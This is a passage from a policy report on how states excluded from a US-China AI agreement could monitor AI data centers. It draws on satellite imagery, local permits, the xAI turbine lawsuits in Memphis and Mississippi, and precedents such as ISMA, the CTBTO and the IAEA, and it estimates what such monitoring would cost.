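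A government can also ask satellite companies to restrict images of its own territory. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with satellite companies it did not name to limit the distribution of images that Russia could exploit. A state with a secret data center could make the same request and describe the site as a military target, and outsiders would have little way to judge whether that was true.

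### Secrets at the town hall

Permits and utility records help fill the gaps in satellite images, but developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before discussing a project. Virginia has more data centers than almost anywhere else, and Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby of the University of Mary Washington found in 2025 that 25 of the 31 localities they examined there had signed such agreements.

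Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, such as keeping landowners from raising their prices. Nondisclosure agreements usually don't exempt a project from public permits, so analysts may still find its generators listed in an air quality application. But they may find the application late, and under the name of an unfamiliar subsidiary. Google's local company in The Dalles, Oregon, was called Design LLC.

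The Dalles also shows how hard it can be to get a simple number. In 2021 The Oregonian, a newspaper, asked how much water Google's data centers used, and the city went to court to withhold the figure as a trade secret. It gave up in December 2022, and the records showed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water. Analysts can use such a figure to check a site's evaporative cooling, which in turn indicates its power use.

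The newspaper won because Oregon has a public records law and a court to enforce it. The dispute took over a year. A foreign government might be able to file the same kind of request in some American states, or hire someone local to do it, but the request would be conspicuous, and construction could be well advanced before the government got an answer.

### China closes its databases

In China, the national government is more often the obstacle. In April 2023 CNKI, the country's main academic database, cut foreign universities and libraries off from some of its collections, including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Wind, a financial data company, had also restricted foreign users' access to some details about Chinese companies, which analysts use to trace ownership. That July, China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data "related to national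 security and interests." The law doesn't define that phrase precisely, so a researcher in China who collects data center permits can't be sure that doing so is legal.

The Wall Street Journal reported that the limits were partly a reaction to American think tanks using Chinese public sources to write about sensitive subjects. If so, open-source monitoring helped to close off its own sources. An analyst who publishes every document behind a finding lets others check the work, but also shows the watched government which documents to remove. This risk may be part of independent verification, and it affects later researchers more than the analyst who publishes.

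China has not closed off every source, and both C4ADS and SemiAnalysis have found useful Chinese records since then. But both relied on people who read Chinese and knew where to look, and a source available this year may be gone next year. Foreign governments that expect to need Chinese records later would do well to save copies now.

### Who pays the observers, and where do they live?

The organizations that publish the most detailed work on AI data centers are nearly all American. Epoch AI is based in San Francisco, the Federation of American Scientists in Washington, and SynMax in Houston. SemiAnalysis is also American. They are therefore subject to American law and could receive informal requests like the one Planet received. They also depend on American satellite companies for many of their sharpest images.

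Being based in the United States doesn't seem to have made these groups lenient toward it so far. Most of the sites on Epoch AI's list are American, and the Federation of American Scientists publishes estimates of where the United States keeps nuclear bombs in Europe. Officials have tolerated such work on nuclear weapons for decades. They might be less tolerant if a foreign government used an American group's findings to accuse Washington of violating an agreement.

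Funding creates other ties. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, has received much of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. The Center for a New American Security, which estimated how many chips smugglers had taken to China, accepts donations from defense contractors, technology companies and governments. Commercial trackers need to please their customers, many of them investors, who care more about when a site will open than about whether it complies with a treaty.

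A donor's interests don't prove that a finding is wrong, and Epoch AI publishes enough of its method for others to check many of its estimates. But funding can come with conditions that readers don't know about. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems for testing AI models. The contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's role until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch AI later said it should have negotiated harder to be open about that role. The contract concerned a test, not data-center tracking, but a foreign ministry would want to know whether any similar contract covers the trackers it relies on.

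These observers also watch China much less thoroughly than the United States. China's share of the sites on Epoch AI's September list was about a third of its estimated share of AI computing capacity, perhaps partly because the list leaves out most small sites. The causes are probably practical, but the effect on an excluded state is the same as if the trackers had decided to favor China. The United States could fairly complain that outsiders hold it to a stricter standard.

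## Does exposure make powerful states and companies change course?

Exposure rarely makes a powerful state or company change course unless someone can take the evidence to an institution with the power to act on it. Grant and Keohane's test of accountability requires a standard and a penalty as well as information, and a photograph supplies only the information. The best-documented case involving an AI company is the dispute over the gas turbines that powered xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis. Aerial photographs showed far more turbines than xAI had asked to keep. Many were later removed, but the photographs may not have been the reason.

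### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

In 2024 xAI brought temporary gas turbines to Colossus because grid power was short. That August the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit that represents community groups, wrote to the Shelby County health department to object that the turbines had no permits. SELC had little official information. According to its *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024), repeated attempts to obtain documents had produced nothing relevant. One press report on the turbines' make and size had apparently relied on satellite images from an X user with no connection to xAI.

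The health department said temporary turbines didn't need permits, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*. SELC then obtained aerial photographs that showed 35 turbines at the site in the spring of 2025, when xAI was applying for a permit for 15.

The Federation of American Scientists describes this as a clear violation, saying that the county offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and the company installed 35. Local reports contradict this account. The health department granted the permit only in July 2025, and it covered 15 permanent turbines, according to the Memphis Flyer. The temporary turbines ran under a 364-day exemption, according to the Tri-State Defender, another Memphis newspaper. The photographs therefore did not show xAI exceeding a permit, because it had none, and they could not settle the legal question of whether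 it needed one.

By October 19, 2025, a satellite image showed only 12 turbines. The federation credits public complaints. But that spring, the local chamber of commerce had said that the site had reached full operational capacity and that some temporary turbines would be removed. By May, the utility was also supplying 150 MW from the grid. xAI would probably have needed fewer turbines even if nobody had complained, though the complaints may have sped up their removal.

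SELC appealed against the permit on behalf of the civil rights organization NAACP and a local group called Young, Gifted & Green. Wittenberg (2025), in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines*, reported that xAI had operated as many as 35 turbines for months without pollution controls. After a seven-hour hearing in December 2025, the county's Air Pollution Control Board sided with xAI by six votes to one. xAI's lawyer told the board that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud". The county's lawyer agreed that it was ambiguous and said the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told the department that such turbines didn't need permits. SELC complained that the board had never considered the merits.

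The board also counted the removal of the temporary turbines in xAI's favor. Residents got fewer turbines, and the county's lawyer said the remaining ones were subject to strict monitoring. But xAI paid no penalty in the appeal for the months before the removal, and its case was stronger because it had removed the evidence of the alleged offense before anyone ruled on it.

### More turbines in Mississippi

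The EPA then revised its rules. The NAACP and its lawyers said the revision confirmed that large gas turbines had always needed permits. By then xAI had built a second gas plant to power Colossus 2. The plant is in Southaven, Mississippi, less than ten miles from the Memphis neighborhood that had fought the first one. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI in July 2025 that these turbines would be exempt from permits too, because each sat on a trailer and would stay less than 12 months. Nearly two weeks after the EPA's decision, a journalist's thermal drone footage showed turbines without permits still running in Southaven, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

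The NAACP sued in April 2026, with much better evidence than SELC had in 2024. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) includes an aerial photograph of 18 turbines from October 31, 2025, and a thermal image from the same day in which at least nine were operating. Satellite images from February, March and April 2026 show 27. The complaint also identifies the models, so anybody can work out the plant's capacity:

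(14 × 13) + (4 × 22) + (9 × 25) = 495 MW

These numbers came from emails as well as pictures. xAI's own consultants had emailed the state regulator as turbines arrived, and the emails are exhibits in the case. The regulator therefore already knew how many turbines there were and had decided not to require a permit. The pictures still gave the plaintiffs evidence that did not depend on xAI or the regulator.

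The plaintiffs could bypass that regulator because the federal Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters in federal court. For some violations they must first give 60 days' notice, and they can't sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting the case. The Act also requires a permit before anyone builds a major source of pollution, and for a plant like this one the threshold is 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The NAACP estimates that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog.

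xAI meanwhile kept adding turbines. It had 57 at Southaven by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and a Defense Department official had by then asked the court to dismiss the suit. The Justice Department argued that the NAACP was threatening national security by trying to cut off power to AI that the military uses, the Mississippi Free Press reported. In October xAI told an appeals court that American forces relied on its Grok model for targeting in a current conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

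*xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the trial court refused a Justice Department request to end the case on October 19, then denied xAI's motion to dismiss on October 30. In the second ruling, Judge Debra Brown found that the plant was not a "mobile source" and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. She also rejected xAI's argument that citizen suits are unconstitutional, reasoning that the plaintiffs were suing over harm to themselves. The Justice Department has kept trying to end the case. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reported on October 24 that the department had filed a claim against the NAACP itself, asking the court to declare that the government could do so.

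The October 30 ruling allows the case to continue but doesn't order xAI to turn anything off. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting from August 1, 2025, when the first turbines arrived, until the ruling would cost at most about $57 million. The total would be much larger if the court counted each turbine separately. Mississippi's governor puts xAI's investment in the state at roughly $20 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. An order to shut down the turbines would therefore probably worry the company more than a fine.

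An excluded state would find it hard to copy this lawsuit. The NAACP has members near the plant, including a nurse less than a mile away who wears earplugs at night to block the noise. A foreign government worried about a training run has no comparable injury to show a judge. It could give its evidence to a local group, but the group would want cleaner air, and an operator can satisfy air pollution law by getting a permit and installing the required controls. Mississippi has already approved 41 turbines for Southaven, and the Southern Environmental Law Center has appealed that decision (*Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi*, 2026). The plaintiffs could win everything they asked for without reducing Colossus 2's computing capacity.

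### China kept building

The Chinese silos are a simpler case because no treaty limited how many China could build, so the analysts' excellent evidence did not show a breach. *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) reports that China's foreign ministry told the Associated Press in July 2021 that it was not aware of the situation at Hami. Some Chinese media suggested that the silos were wind farms.

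There is no sign that the publicity slowed construction. The three fields ended up with more silos than the first reports had counted. Independent estimates of China's stockpile have risen from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 620. China might have built even more if the fields had stayed secret, but nobody has offered evidence of that.

Chinese leaders may not have minded the attention. Tong Zhao, then at the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center in Beijing, suggested that they might have decided a bigger arsenal would make rivals respect China and act with more restraint. An arsenal can have that effect only if rivals know about it, so exposure wouldn't shame a government that wants its arsenal to be seen.

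American officials made much more use of the discovery. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, raised China's growing arsenal at a meeting of Asian and Pacific foreign ministers that August. His department invited China to discuss ways to reduce the risk of an arms race, although Beijing had repeatedly refused to join three-way talks with the United States and Russia in 2020. Republicans in Congress cited the silos as a reason to modernize American nuclear forces faster.

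Admiral Charles Richard, who led Strategic Command, welcomed the amateurs' work. "I usually have to pay someone to do that," he said, and he encouraged them to keep looking. Their findings gave the Pentagon free evidence of China's buildup. The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* points out that the Pentagon was already using that buildup to argue for a hugely expensive modernization program and had published little evidence of its own.

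### Can exposure feed an arms race?

In their article for Good Authority, Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg also argue that public images can push leaders toward confrontation. A government that learns something secretly can raise it privately, or wait. Once the pictures are published, voters and legislators expect a response, and leaders have less freedom to choose one. In 1962, the Kennedy administration kept the first days of the Cuban missile crisis secret, even though an election was a few weeks away. Commercial satellites would make such secrecy much harder today.

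The reaction in Congress in 2021 fits this argument. But American officials had been warning of a Chinese buildup before anyone outside government found the fields. Without the pictures, Congress would have heard the same warnings with less evidence, and people tend to make worse guesses when they have little evidence. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1984 projection was several times too high, as was Karber's figure of 3,000 warheads.

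Public evidence also gives skeptics something specific to discuss. When the Hami field became news, Vipin Narang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that China might not fill every silo. He could not have made that point in public if the evidence had been shared only in a classified briefing.

On balance, the reply is convincing for silos, which take years to build and leave governments plenty of time to think. It is weaker when outsiders can see only part of what matters. A rival who can count silos but not missiles may assume the worst about the missiles. Similarly, outsiders can estimate how much computing an AI data center could do but not what it is doing, so a rival may assume that a new gigawatt campus is training a single enormous model. Trackers could reduce this risk by reporting, next to a site's capacity, the small share of computing that developers usually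 spend on final training runs.

Exposure can also reassure people. Learning that Horinger is so much smaller than Colossus 2 would calm an American official who feared that China was about to overtake the United States, though it might alarm a Chinese official.

### Do maps of data centers help attackers?

The case for secrecy has become stronger since the war with Iran, because the US government has described an AI company's data centers as part of its war effort. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief AI officer, wrote in a statement to the court in the Southaven case that xAI's model had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, and warned that cutting the data center's power would weaken the military. An enemy could infer from that statement alone, without Epoch AI's work, that the data center is worth attacking.

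Publishing a large data center's location probably adds little to the danger from a hostile state. The building can't move, so an attacker could use last year's picture. Companies usually announce these sites, and permits often give the address. Colossus 2 has "MACROHARD" written on its roof in letters large enough to read from space, and the NAACP's complaint includes a satellite image of the site and the street address of its power plant. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used American companies' images in the war.

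Detailed labels are harder to justify. Epoch AI outlines the substations, generators and cooling equipment at many sites, which could save time for a saboteur with no training in reading images. The benefit to an attacker is modest, since utilities sometimes publish the same information, as the one in Memphis did for two substations. Still, it is more important for monitors to publish a site's capacity and construction dates than to show which transformer feeds which building. They could give the detailed version only to other analysts who want to check the work. But everybody else would then have to trust those analysts, and an excluded state would need to make sure that its own analysts were among them.

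### What non-nuclear states have obtained

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have been in a similar position to excluded states for more than fifty years. They can appeal to Article VI, which obliges every party to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith, and they can do so at a conference that reviews the treaty about every five years. When a nuclear power publishes no figures on its arsenal, other delegations can argue from independent estimates, such as those of the Federation of American Scientists.

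At the 2010 conference they obtained some official numbers. On the opening day, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced that the United States would publish the size of its stockpile. The figure was 5,113 warheads, within 13 of Kristensen and Norris's estimate. Britain announced a ceiling of 225 warheads before the conference ended. It is hard to know how much credit independent analysts deserve, but keeping the American total secret protected very little once they could estimate it so closely.

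It is easier to get nuclear powers to disclose their warhead numbers than to disarm. In 2021 Britain raised its ceiling to 260 warheads and said it would stop publishing figures for its operational stockpile, and it faced no penalty. The review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty work by consensus, so a nuclear power can block any criticism of itself. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. Article VI of the treaty sets no deadline and no number of warheads, so even a perfect estimate of a state's arsenal can't prove that the state has broken it.

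Many of these countries eventually wrote a stricter standard themselves. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Excluded states could write a similar treaty on AI, and their monitors could measure the United States and China against it, although it would not bind either country.

### When exposure has worked

Exposure has had the most effect where a binding rule already existed and someone had the power and desire to enforce it. Iran, for example, already had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA when satellite images of its Natanz nuclear site were published. Inspectors arrived within about two months, and the UN Security Council later imposed sanctions. Iran was also much weaker than the governments that wanted to punish it.

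| What outsiders exposed | Rule at issue | Who could act | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines in Memphis | Air permits, with a disputed exemption | County board | xAI removed the temporary turbines, and the board upheld its permit |
| Turbines in Southaven | Federal air permits | Federal court | The case continues, and xAI has added turbines |
| Chinese missile silos | No limit on silos | Nobody | China kept building |
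| Enrichment plant at Natanz | Iran's safeguards agreement | IAEA and Security Council | Inspections, then sanctions |
| TSMC silicon in a Huawei chip | American export controls | US government | TSMC reportedly stopped supplying the customer |

The evidence also has to show the thing that the rule restricts. A photograph of 27 turbines is useful to a court because air pollution law applies to turbines, and a company can't easily dispute the number. Photographs of cooling towers would be much less useful under an agreement that limited training runs, since the operator could say that the site's chips were answering customers' questions rather than training a model.

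Few of these conditions exist for AI today. No binding international agreement limits training runs, chips or data centers, so a government that discovered a huge undeclared training run could not accuse anyone of violating one. American export controls limit who may have advanced chips, and evidence from outsiders can lead to action under them, as the Huawei teardown did. But the United States decides when to enforce those controls, and it wrote them to restrain China rather than itself.

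Local planning rules can stop a data center altogether, which air permits seldom do. According to García Herrero, some 75 American projects were blocked or delayed in a single quarter, which suggests that residents currently have more influence over where AI companies build than any foreign government does. Residents have this influence because local officials need their votes and can refuse a project before construction starts. A state excluded from the agreement has no votes in Mississippi or Inner Mongolia, so it would have to rely mainly on embarrassing the agreement's members or withholding something they want.

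## What would excluded states need to run monitoring of their own?

A group of excluded states could watch 100 known AI data centers for perhaps $3 million to $9 million a year. Raising that money would probably be easier than agreeing on who controls the images and what to do with a finding. France ran into both problems in 1978, when it proposed a satellite agency to serve every country.

### France's satellite agency

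In 1978, only the United States and the Soviet Union had satellites good enough to check arms agreements. That May, the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, told a United Nations special session on disarmament that other countries should have the same ability. The French Government (1978) followed with a memorandum proposing an International Satellite Monitoring Agency (ISMA), which any UN member could join. The agency would begin by interpreting images from other countries' satellites, then build stations to receive them directly, and finally launch its own satellites.

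A UN group of experts from 13 countries, none of them a superpower, spent two years on the idea. Its final report was the 120-page *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (United Nations, 1981). Dorn (1987), in *Peacekeeping Satellites*, a sympathetic history of such proposals, gives the experts' cost estimates:

| Stage | What ISMA would own | Estimated cost, in 1980 prices |
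|---|---|---|
| 1 | A center for interpreting images | $8 million to set up, then $25–30 million a year, plus any images it had to buy |
| 2 | Ten receiving stations | $60–80 million to build |
| 3 | Three satellites | About $1 billion |

American consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980, so the first stage alone would cost $100 million or more a year in today's money. The experts thought even the complete system would cost far less than 1 percent of the world's annual arms spending. They concluded that ISMA was feasible and useful, that it could grow in stages, and that international law didn't forbid it.

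The United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable". According to Dorn, American officials doubted that its members could agree on how to make decisions or who should see the data. They also argued that the parties to an agreement could verify it best themselves, which would leave other countries with no role in verification. The Soviet Union abstained in the first two General Assembly votes and voted against ISMA in 1982, objecting that its monitoring would not be tied to actual disarmament. The resolution passed by 126 votes to 9, with the United States among 11 abstainers.

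But creating the agency required a treaty, not just a resolution, and no government took the lead in negotiating one. Hashimoto (1994), in *Verification Systems from Outer Space*, thinks the superpowers' opposition made ISMA impossible because nobody else had the technology. ISMA's first stage depended on the superpowers' pictures, so they could stop it by refusing to supply any. Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA at the time, later decided the American position had been a mistake. "We wanted exclusive control over the data we could gather," he wrote.

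That obstacle is much smaller now. The United Nations' preliminary report *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979) said ISMA would need images with pixels of three to five meters to detect large facilities and about half a meter to describe most weapons. Only a few governments had half-meter images then. Companies now sell images twice as sharp, so a new agency could start work without images from the American or Chinese government.

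France's rules would suit excluded states badly, however. ISMA could have monitored an existing agreement only if every party to it agreed. A country that felt threatened could have asked for an investigation, but ISMA would have needed the consent of the country being investigated. The Security Council could also have ordered one, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Under these rules, ISMA could not have monitored a US-China agreement on AI unless both governments consented. Excluded states would have to leave the consent rule out of any new agency's charter.

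### What the test-ban network shares

Governments have built a shared system for detecting nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, because nine of the countries that must ratify it have not done so, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. In the meantime, a preparatory commission, usually known as the CTBTO, runs the monitoring network. At the end of 2025 the network had 293 certified stations out of a planned 321, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactive material.

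All 187 countries that have signed the treaty are entitled to the data, whether or not they could afford their own network. More than 30 gigabytes a day go from the stations to Vienna and on to member states, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. A government without seismologists can do little with raw seismic records, so the commission also trains analysts and installs computer systems. Its 2026 budget is $139.31 million, according to CTBTO's *The Organization*. That averages about $745,000 per signatory, though they don't all pay the same amount.

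Excluded states could copy this rule on sharing more easily than the network itself. The United States and China have both signed the treaty and host monitoring stations, but they would be unlikely to let outsiders put sensors in their data centers. Even if they did, they could make the operators switch the sensors off, as the Soviet Union did with the American seismologists in Kazakhstan.

Data shared with governments is also not necessarily public. Each government nominates the people who may use the data portal, according to CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal*. A researcher without a nomination must get a scientific proposal approved and sign a confidentiality contract, CTBTO explains, and at most three people may request data under each contract. This procedure would be little help to an NGO that wanted to check an accusation the same week.

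The dispute over the suspected Chinese test of June 2020 shows both the value of such a network and how governments can misuse its findings. On February 6, 2026, the day of the American accusation, CTBTO (2026) said its network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. CTBTO (2026) added on February 17 that the two events it had recorded were much smaller and came 12 seconds apart. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had searched several geological databases and found no seismic event at the test site that day (*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*), so the shared network had apparently detected something that those databases lacked.

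China's ambassador in Vienna then cited the CTBTO's first statement as a refutation of the American charge (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The statement did not refute the charge, because a network that can identify only explosions above 500 tonnes can't rule out a smaller test. Governments would quote an AI monitoring center in the same way, so whenever the center reported finding nothing, it would need to state the smallest site it could have found.

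### The IAEA's reading room

The International Atomic Energy Agency employs both inspectors and analysts who review public information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the agency's Open Source Information System, a database that twice a day collects news reports, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts containing nuclear keywords. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts its relevance. An analyst responsible for that country then confirms or discards the item. This review takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day. The agency uses the results in its yearly review of each country's nuclear program.

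It also analyzes satellite images in-house. Ulrich and colleagues note that it used them for its 2018 report on North Korea, which had expelled its inspectors nine years earlier.

Krawec proposes a public version of the database for AI, covering model releases, patents, company disclosures and hardware shipments. She considers this highly feasible because researchers could build it without permission from any government or company, though she expects it to have gaps. It would be a sensible first project for excluded states, which could also use it to preserve copies of Chinese records that may later disappear.

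However, the IAEA learns a good deal by comparing these sources with a country's declarations and inspectors' measurements there. Excluded states would have neither. They could use company announcements as a rough substitute for declarations, although companies would not announce secret sites. The Federation of American Scientists used announcements this way when it compared Khazna's progress reports with pictures of the site in Ajman.

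### A budget for 100 sites

Epoch AI's list has 99 sites, so 100 is a reasonable number to plan for. Suppose the analysts want one picture a month of an area five kilometers square around each, which should take in the buildings, the substation and any land the owner might build on next:

100 sites × 25 square kilometers × 12 months = 30,000 square kilometers a year

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, depending on the place, the supplier and the resolution. The year's images would cost $450,000 at $15 per square kilometer and $6 million at $200. Analysts who need to count cooling fans would probably pay more than the lowest price.

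Excluded states could reduce the bill to between $150,000 and $2 million by following construction on free Sentinel-2 images and buying high-resolution ones only every three months. Epoch AI needed only seven high-resolution images to follow the Horinger campus from bare land to running fans. A center might still want to buy more images than it needs, so that its orders don't reveal which sites it suspects.

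Twenty analysts at $150,000 each, an invented but plausible figure that includes overheads, would cost $3 million. Monthly images would bring the total to about $3.5 million to $9 million. If 20 countries shared this equally, each would pay between $170,000 and $450,000.

This budget covers only known sites. Searching for new ones with sharp images would be far more expensive. Inner Mongolia has an area of about 1.18 million square kilometers, so photographing all of it once would cost about $18 million at the lowest price and $236 million at $200 per square kilometer. Searchers would have to rely on free images, company records and tips, and buy sharp images only of places that looked suspicious.

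The license matters as well as the price. Ulrich and colleagues warn that commercial licenses can restrict the public distribution of images. If a center couldn't publish its images or show them to all its members, everyone else would have to trust its findings without seeing the evidence.

### Grants, purchases, a center or satellites

Excluded states could organize this work in at least four ways:

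| Arrangement | Cost | Independence | Time to first results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to existing NGOs | Lowest, since the NGOs already have staff and methods | Weak while most of them are American | Weeks |
| Purchases from suppliers in several countries | $450,000 to $6 million a year for 100 sites, before pay | Better, since no single government controls every supplier | Weeks, if a government already has analysts |
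| A shared analysis center | About $3.5 million to $9 million a year on the budget above | Strong for the analysis, no better than its suppliers for the images | Probably a year or more |
| Jointly owned satellites | Hundreds of millions of dollars, on ISMA's estimates | Strongest for choosing what to photograph | Several years |

Grants would do the most good on smaller sites and on China, where existing NGOs have done the least. But government funding also gives critics a reason to doubt an NGO's findings. So the grant contract should be public and give the donor no say over what the NGO publishes.

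Buying images from companies in several countries protects against a hold like the one Planet imposed in 2026 only if the suppliers answer to governments with different interests. American and Chinese companies would be a poor pair under a joint US-China agreement, so a buyer should include at least one supplier from a third country. Free public images could also become harder to get. Dorn recounts a warning from Caesar Voûte, a Dutch remote-sensing specialist, that using satellites for politically sensitive monitoring might make governments less willing to release images for ordinary purposes such as managing natural resources.

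A shared center has a working precedent. In 1993 the Western European Union, a defense alliance, opened a satellite center at Torrejón in Spain. According to Hashimoto, the center began by analyzing pictures from existing French, American and European civilian satellites while it waited for Helios 1, a reconnaissance satellite that France, Italy and Spain were developing. This was roughly ISMA's first stage on a regional scale. However, the Western European Union's members were already allies, and excluded states might not be.

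### What the Gulf states bought

Several governments in and around the Persian Gulf already own satellites, and the war with Iran gave them a strong reason to want more. Kelevitch argues that they have mostly replaced dependence on the United States with dependence on somebody else. The United Arab Emirates has the best system, five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimeters. The Emirati company Space42 decides what they image, and the United States can't switch them off. But Space42 built them with the Finnish company Iceye, and Finland applies the EU's export controls.

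China launched all five of the satellites that Pakistan put into orbit in the 16 months to April 2026. European manufacturers built Turkey's highest-resolution optical satellite.

Kelevitch is right that none of these countries is self-sufficient, but owning satellites delays the effect of losing a supplier. If China refused to launch Pakistan's next satellite, Pakistan would still have the ones already in orbit. Finland could block spare parts or a replacement for the Emirati fleet, but the present satellites should keep working for a while. A customer of Planet, by contrast, lost access to new images within days. The delay gives an owner time to find another supplier, which would be very useful if an agreement's members started withholding images.

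A state that owns satellites may still not get the images it needs. The Turkish satellite has 70-centimeter pixels, which are too coarse for counting cooling fans. The Emirati satellites have a fine enough nominal resolution, but they use radar. Epoch AI developed its cooling method on optical images, and an analyst would have to test whether it works on radar images. For now, either country's satellites would be more useful for following construction than for estimating power.

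Political rivalry can also keep neighbors from sharing. In August 2026, Saudi Arabia signed a defense pact with Turkey and Pakistan rather than with the Emirates, although the Emirates had better satellites and were much closer. Kelevitch attributes this to a rift between Abu Dhabi and the other capitals. A monitoring group could split in the same way. The Emirates also have large data centers and might not want a joint fleet to photograph them. Members would need to agree in advance on who can order a picture, whether another member can block the order, and who receives the result. American officials predicted that ISMA would get stuck on these questions.

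### Rules for a finding

A monitoring body would start with little authority, so a few serious errors could ruin it. Its first rule should be to state how sure it is of each part of a finding. Analysts who estimate a site's IT power should give a range and the chance that the true figure falls within it, as Epoch AI does. They should rate their confidence separately for the owner, the type of chip and the use of the chips. Otherwise readers may assume that a guess about a training run is as reliable as a count of cooling towers.

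Faked images are a growing danger, so a center should not accept a picture as proof merely because it looks right. It could buy images directly from the satellite operator and immediately record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the file. Analysts can't use the hash to detect changes made before the file arrived. To check for those, they need a second image from a satellite with a different owner, such as the Sentinel-2 images that The Washington Post's reporters compared with Iranian pictures. Even genuine images can mislead if the site's owner has installed dummy equipment, so an important finding should also rest on another kind of evidence, such as heat or power records.

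The accused government or company should have a chance to answer. At a 1982 meeting in Versailles, scientists from the Pugwash movement, which brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War, drafted guidelines for an international satellite system. Dorn reports that they wanted its operator to give the observed country the same data as the country that had requested them. An AI monitoring center could send its images and calculations to the site's owner and allow, say, 14 days for a reply, which it would publish with the finding. Epoch AI might have caught its mistake about Microsoft's Fairwater site sooner this way, if Microsoft had chosen to answer. The owner could use the 14 days to hide something, so analysts should collect all the images they need before they send the notice. If the owner doesn't reply in time, the center should publish anyway.

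When the center corrects an error, it should leave the old figure visible beside the new one, explain the change, and tell every government that received the original. Lewis and Eveleth did much of this when they corrected their date for the start of work at Yumen. A government that has already used the wrong figure in a speech will be less eager to see it corrected, so the center should be able to publish corrections without its members' approval.

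### From a finding to an inspection

Governments struggle to turn evidence into an inspection even when they have a treaty. The CTBTO trains inspectors and planned a large exercise in Namibia for 2026, but no country can demand a real inspection until the test-ban treaty enters into force. Countries therefore cannot demand an inspection to investigate suspicions about June 2020.

The IAEA offers a better model. According to Krawec, it considers open sources and information that governments volunteer about one another. An AI agreement could similarly require its technical body to accept reports from non-members, compare them with what it already knows, and answer in writing by a fixed date. The body would still decide whether to send inspectors. But excluded states could show others a written refusal, and the procedure would make their reports harder to ignore.

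If the agreement had no such clause, excluded states would have to give their evidence to a member government and hope it acted. Washington would probably be glad to pursue a good lead about a hidden Chinese data center, and Beijing one about an American site, but neither would have much reason to pursue something both had decided to tolerate.

### NGOs or a treaty body?

The case for leaving monitoring to NGOs rests largely on speed and freedom. NGOs already do this work, and no hostile government can veto their findings. International agreements can take much longer. France promoted an International Satellite Monitoring Agency (ISMA) for five years, but the only result was a study. The test-ban treaty has been open for signature for 30 years and is still not in force. A treaty body might also keep its data from the public, as the test-ban treaty's organization (CTBTO) largely does, and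 its members might suppress a finding that embarrassed an ally. An NGO can publish quickly and correct its mistakes without causing a diplomatic incident.

A treaty body would have steadier funding than an NGO because its members would owe contributions every year, while an NGO can lose its main donor. The treaty body's members would own the archive and could demand to see the evidence. It could also speak to the parties to an agreement as the representative of many governments, which an NGO can't do. But its members could still hold its budget down, as the CTBTO's members did when they froze its budget for 2026 and 2027, before any adjustment for inflation, while some of its equipment was wearing out.

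The excluded states could start without a treaty or satellites of their own. ISMA needed a treaty because it was to be a UN agency, and it needed the superpowers because they had the satellites. A dozen governments could now hire analysts and buy images under an ordinary contract, and pay NGOs to maintain a public database. They could negotiate a treaty later, once they knew which rules worked. Their own satellites should probably come last, unless suppliers began refusing to sell images of data centers. Satellites would take years to build, so the group would be wise to agree on a design and a manufacturer well before it needed them.
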